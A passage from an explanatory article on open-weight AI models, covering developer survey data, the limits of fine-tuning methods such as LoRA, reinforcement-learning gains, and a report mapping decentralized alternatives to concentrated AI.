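### Developers use open models, but often alongside closed ones

Mozilla, which advocates openness in AI, reports that 79 percent of the developers in its survey used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Using competing services side by side (multi-homing) is easy with these models, as it is with ordinary chatbots but not with social networks.

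Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products. Mozilla attributes this gap to tools rather than the models' abilities. When it asked about difficulties with open models, 27 percent of respondents named the cost of computing, 26 percent security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24 percent maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Developers who need a reliable service therefore face some of the same chores that discourage people from hosting a Mastodon instance.

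Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by the amount of text, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers choose among models, so they aren't typical of people who use whatever assistant is on their phone.

Cost also influences which jobs go to open models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that they will increasingly take over repetitive work, such as office tasks that companies automate. Once an open model can do such a job well, paying more for a better closed model brings little benefit. But closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable work, which leaves open ones in what the article calls "a state of perpetual catch-up".

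### Could users carry on if the makers stopped?

If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the ones already published would remain available, since nobody can take back every copy. A company that uses one to sort invoices could keep doing so for years. But if closed models kept improving and no open model replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would fall from three months behind them to 15 months behind in a year.

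Linux users have the source code, so they can find a fault, change a few lines and rebuild the system on an ordinary computer. An open-weight model comes without the equivalent materials. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Projects such as OLMo and Marin do publish their data and code, but anyone rebuilding one of their models would still have to pay for the computing.

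What users can do is fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A common method, LoRA, leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

*W*(new) = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the two thin matrices together contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Training only *A* and *B* takes far less memory than training *W*, so a hospital could adapt a mid-sized model to its own records on one server.

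Further training can add a lot to a model if its maker has left room for improvement. DeepSeek-V3 solved 39 percent of the problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on the same base model to make DeepSeek-R1, which solved 80 percent. The company put the cost of this extra training at about $294,000, a small fraction of the base model's cost.

Outsiders gained much less when the maker had already done this work. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which its maker had trained with reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 percent on the same competition, only slightly above QwQ-32B's 76.6, and its score for following instructions was lower, at 81.5 compared with 83.4.

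Fine-tunes also don't accumulate the way Linux contributions do. Torvalds can combine a new printer driver with a faster file system, and both stay in the next version. Two people who fine-tune the same model each change its behavior throughout, so combining their versions often makes both skills worse. LoRA matrices made for GLM-5.2 generally won't work on a new model with different weights, so their owner can reuse the training examples but has to train again. Users can therefore adapt and maintain a model by fine-tuning it, but a new generation still depends on someone with a large data center.

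The supply of open-weight models doesn't depend on one particular company. Chinese start-ups, Amazon, Nvidia and public institutions release models for different reasons, so they are unlikely to stop all at once. Mozilla cites a Swiss consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. Governments could still restrict such releases, and Mozilla notes that the US government considered a ban in 2026 but decided against it.

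### A map of the alternatives

The Decentralization Research Center, which advocates decentralization, published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, in October 2026. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and concludes that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated but that every other layer of AI has working alternatives.

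This agrees with the record of internet training runs, and the concession about training is more convincing coming from an advocate. The claim about working alternatives needs more caution because the case studies of three of the systems come from the people who built them. A system can also work without attracting many users, as Diaspora still does.

The Decentralization Research Center also finds that the alternatives don't need to match the frontier, and that most of them fall outside a safety debate focused on a few frontier systems. A speech model for a small language or a crop-disease detector on a farmer's phone can be valuable without being the most capable AI. But the layers aren't independent. A cooperative that hosts and fine-tunes Kimi K3 can choose its own rules and keep its data private. It still needs chips from the concentrated layer, and it got its model from a company that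 may not give away the next one.
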